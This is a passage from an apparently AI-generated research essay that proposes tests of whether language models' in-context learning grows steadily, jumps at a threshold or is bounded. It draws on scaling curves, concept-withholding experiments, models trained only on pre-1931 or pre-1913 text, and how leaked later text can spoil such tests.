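| Fifth | 32 | 18.8 | 26.5 |

If each count could be off by one in either direction, the counts for the first three generations fit all three curves. The fourth generation's count can distinguish doubling from levelling off at 30, but not from levelling off at 100. None of these counts can rule out a threshold just beyond the latest model.

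Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. They fitted curves to the prediction error of small transformers with 4 to 34 million weights, using several independent samples of training runs. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart when extended, because the estimates of the lowest error the models could reach varied widely. Such estimates become reliable only once a curve starts to flatten. When the researchers compared two transformer designs, their forecast for large models showed one eventually overtaking the other if each design had its own limit, but not if they shared one.

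Trying too few training settings can also hide a real trend. Lourie and colleagues saw no regular curve when they tried only 4 settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

### Abilities that are still near zero

Fitting a curve requires scores that have started to change. A model that solves none of 100 problems could have a true success rate of anything up to about 3%, so scores of zero don't show whether the next model is close to succeeding. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues avoids this problem, but only over a short range. Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier research in which scores on some tasks fell as models grew, or fell and then recovered. Giving credit for partly correct answers removes some, but not all, of these irregularities.

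Another approach is to allow many attempts. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task on 0.1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 63% for a model that solves it on 1% of attempts. Running 100 attempts therefore makes it easy to tell apart two models that would both almost always fail on a single attempt. But many attempts also make a lucky guess more likely, especially when the right answer is short.

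### Five tests

The tests below compare what models learn from their context, how that changes between generations, and where the learning carries over.

| Test | Steady-growth view | Threshold view | Bounded view | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning per example on tasks invented after training | Each generation gains more from the same examples | Little change, then a steep rise within a generation or two | Gains on new arrangements of familiar ideas, few on new ideas | Practice on similar tasks; grading that mostly measures presentation |
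| Gains late in a long context | Gains last longer with each generation | Later material starts to help more than earlier material | Gains stop once the model has identified the familiar parts | Later cases that are easier or repeat earlier ones |
| Improvement across unrelated fields at once | Gradual, including in fields without new training data | Sudden, including in fields without new training data | Mostly in fields where the company added data | New data in many fields at once; a better harness |
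| The gap between familiar and unfamiliar concepts | Narrows gradually as models grow | Stays wide, then closes quickly | Stays wide, especially for long chains of concepts | Familiar scores already near 100%; leaked concepts |
| Learning that survives a change of harness | More of the gain carries over with each generation | The model starts to rebuild its methods in any harness | The gain shrinks without ready-made strategies | A harness that discards the model's record |

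For the first test, researchers should write the tasks after the company has fixed the weights, and score each model with and without examples, so they don't mistake greater knowledge for faster learning. They should also grade understanding separately from presentation, because strict checklists made CL-bench scores hard to interpret.

A simultaneous rise in scores on law, chemistry and music would be informative only if the company hadn't recently collected training data in all three. Outside researchers rarely know whether it has, but they could choose a few obscure fields in advance, write questions on them, keep the questions private, and test each new model on them. A sudden rise in these scores would favour the threshold view over steady growth, while no rise would favour the bounded view.

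GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed greatly between harnesses that preserved different parts of its record. A harness test that takes the record away shows only whether the model needs it, and nobody disputes that it does. A better test would let a model learn a job in one harness, move its full record to another with different tools, and compare its performance there with a fresh copy's.

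### Gains that continue late in a long context

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) followed learning over a very long context in PFLM, a model with 300 million weights that had never seen a human language. Each training sequence came from a new, small random program with 8 to 32 interacting parts, so PFLM could reduce its error only by working out the current program from the symbols it had already read.

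The researchers then fixed the weights and gave PFLM Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. It read one byte at a time. A byte is a single letter in English but about a third of a character in Chinese. A model that treats every possible byte as equally likely needs 8 bits to encode each one. PFLM's figure fell steadily as it read, and after a million bytes (about 200,000 words of English) it was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language.

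How long the gains lasted depended on the material. PFLM also processed several sequences of zeros and ones, for which guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol. In the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, each term follows from the binary digits of its position, and PFLM's loss fell to 0.04 bits after a million symbols. On the Kolakoski sequence, which lists the lengths of its own runs of repeated symbols, the loss was 0.11 bits after 100,000 symbols and 0.13 after a million, so learning had stopped. PFLM learned nothing on the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them.

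These results count against the strictest bounded view, because PFLM's weights contained no words to recognise. The smooth improvement on Wikipedia also fits steady growth better than a late surge. But the experiment is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because a model can predict bytes better by learning spelling, common words and repeated phrases without understanding the text. After 8,192 examples of comparing three-digit numbers, PFLM was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when they differed by a fifteenth.

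PFLM was also trained on contexts of about a million bytes, so the test didn't require it to keep learning beyond its training length. The researchers chose the settings of their random programs partly by how well the trained model handled natural language, so a little information about real language entered through their choices, though no text did.

### Withholding a concept

Byrnes's thought experiment about a model that has never seen linear algebra could become a direct test of the bounded view. A smaller branch of mathematics, such as knot theory, would be easier to remove from the training text. The experiment could run as follows:

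1. List the subject's concepts in order, so that each question has a known number of new ideas behind it.
2. Search the training text for the subject's terms, symbols and authors, then use a classifier to find passages that describe the same ideas in other words. Delete whole documents, since a document with a hole in it can reveal what is missing.
3. Train one model on the filtered text. Train a control model of the same design on text that keeps the subject but loses an equal amount of other mathematics.
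4. Ask both models questions that a textbook doesn't answer directly, first without the textbook and then with it in their context.
5. Train a copy of the filtered model on the textbook and its exercises, then ask it the same questions without the book.

The last step distinguishes a limit on in-context learning from a general weakness. If the filtered model fails both with the book in its context and after further training, the book may be inadequate or the model too weak. If the model fails with the book in its context but succeeds after further training, Byrnes's explanation becomes much more plausible.

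Write $F_k$ for the filtered model's score on questions that need a chain of $k$ new concepts, and $C_k$ for the control model's. The share of the gap that the textbook closes is

$$R_k = \frac{F_k^{\text{book}} - F_k^{\text{no book}}}{C_k^{\text{book}} - F_k^{\text{no book}}}$$

Suppose the filtered model scores 5% without the book and 25% with it, and the control scores 65% with the book. Then $R_k$ is 20/60, or a third. On Byrnes's account, $R_k$ should fall towards zero as the chain gets longer, however large the model is. On the steady-growth view, it should rise with each generation, even for long chains. On the threshold view, it could stay near zero for long chains and then rise quickly at nearly every length.

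Telling an existing model to pretend that it doesn't know a whole branch of mathematics would be much easier, but it probably wouldn't work, because models seem to struggle with a similar task. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting leading models to write as people from an earlier period gave convincing results. Fine-tuning did better, though human readers could still tell its output from authentic writing.

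### Models trained on text from before a date

Several groups have trained models only on old text, which withholds every later idea at once. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computing power.

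Their programming test is the closest of these projects to Byrnes's experiment. Text from before 1931 contains no Python code, since the language appeared decades later. The researchers put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, then asked the models to write new programs, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. They ran this test on pairs of models of increasing scale, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on modern text.

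The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct answer was either one simple line of code, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus.

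Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but people knew about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, and a model could easily find a one-character change in 100 attempts. The slow rise fits the steady-growth view, while the kind of answer the models produced fits the bounded view. Testing models on longer programs that depend on several new ideas, such as variables, loops and functions that call themselves, would help distinguish the two views. If larger old-text models could write such programs after seeing the parts only separately, small edits would no longer explain their success.

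Levine and colleagues also propose asking whether models trained only on old text could arrive at later inventions by themselves. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a much harder test than learning relativity from a textbook. Nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed it, so a model's failure would show little about in-context learning.

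### How leakage spoils the test

Even a tiny amount of text from after a model's cutoff date can matter if it leaks into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. If one token in a million came from later text, that would be 54,000 tokens, enough for a short introduction to a subject.

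Later text gets into the training data in several ways. Libraries add catalogue notes to scanned books, and publishers add modern introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The catalogue had dated these journals by the year the series started. Talkie could give some correct details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also found that modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts.

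Modern influence can also enter through further training after the main stage. Levine and colleagues used versions of Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues instead built TypewriterLM's practice answers from the words of pre-1913 passages, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

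Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking models about historical events from before and after the models' cut-off dates. The most successful version of TypewriterLM gave correct information beyond the wording of the question for 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones. The second figure depends on both how many later events leaked and how well the model recalls them. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events had leaked. The true share could be higher, since a model is less likely to recall something that appeared only once in its training data, or lower if some of the answers were lucky guesses.

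A weak model can therefore appear free of leaks because it has retained almost nothing. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on text from 1800 to 1875, had no leaks by this measure, but correctly answered only 0.5% of the questions about earlier events.

Researchers also check for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of later events. Predictions got worse after the cut-off dates for talkie and TypewriterLM, as expected. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, found a similar decline in models without that cut-off, including one whose training data contained the test text. The wording or subject matter of the later passages may be harder to predict, so without a control model for comparison, a decline is weak evidence against a leak.

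### What smaller, older and modern controls add

Testing a smaller model trained on the same filtered text would show whether the questions require learning. If it does as well as the large model when both have the textbook, the models can probably copy the answers from it. Testing models of several sizes would also show whether the ability grows steadily, jumps or levels off as models get larger.

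A model with an earlier training cutoff provides a different kind of control. GPT-1900 and *GPT-1905* each have 3.29 billion weights, but their training text stops five years apart. GPT-1905's training text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. Researchers could give both models Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. If GPT-1905 learned much more from it, that would probably be because its weights already held related concepts.

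These two models are probably too weak for that experiment. GPT-1900 scored 23.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, most of which have four answer choices, so it did no better than guessing. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and they thought they could collect enough old text to train one as capable as the original ChatGPT. If a model of that quality failed, the result would be more informative.

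The comparison with the modern twin is meant to show how much of a failure comes from missing knowledge, but the two sets of text also differ in quality. When Levine and colleagues trained models on old books transcribed by conventional text-recognition software, the models learned 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. An old-text model might fail to learn relativity partly because its training text contained many transcription errors.

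Style can also distort the comparison. Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A fair test would give an old-text model a physics textbook in language it can read easily, without adding explanations that the modern twin doesn't get.

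### What result would count

The strongest evidence against the bounded view would be a filtered model that, using only the textbook and its own notes, scored close to the control on long chains of concepts. The model would also have to solve problems that extend the subject, and fail them without the book. Success on a second withheld subject would make an undetected leak less likely. Researchers could also add known amounts of leaked text to the training data of small models to find out how much would produce the same score.

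The most convincing result for the bounded view would be a capable model that learned the subject through changes to its weights but couldn't learn it from the same book in its context, even with plenty of written reasoning. This would have to hold as models grew, because one model's failure is weak evidence about the next generation, as the curves at the start of this section illustrate.

A sudden rise in $R_k$ between two model sizes would support the threshold view, especially if it appeared in several withheld subjects at once. Researchers would then need to train models of intermediate sizes, because a large gap in size can make steady growth look sudden.

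### Forecasts that depend on the answer

Amodei and Patel give different dates partly because they disagree about how far in-context learning can go. Amodei guesses that an AI video editor will arrive between early 2027 and early 2029, and he expects longer contexts to provide much of the learning it needs. Patel guesses that human-level continual learning will arrive in the early or middle 2030s, which allows time for researchers to find a new way to make learning last.

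An observer who checks only the dates could draw the wrong conclusion. If an AI editor succeeds in 2028 because its developers found a good way to update its weights, Amodei will have been right about the date, but Byrnes will also have been right that real learning needs changing weights. The observer would have to know that the editor's weights had stayed fixed for all six months before crediting in-context learning.

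Someone who rejects in-context learning as a route to general AI doesn't have to expect a late date either. They could believe that language models will stall without lasting memory and still expect general AI in the 2030s, because cheaper computing will let researchers try many new learning methods at the scale of the human brain. Evidence that in-context learning has a ceiling would barely change their forecast, but it would remove one of Amodei's main reasons for expecting success within a few years.
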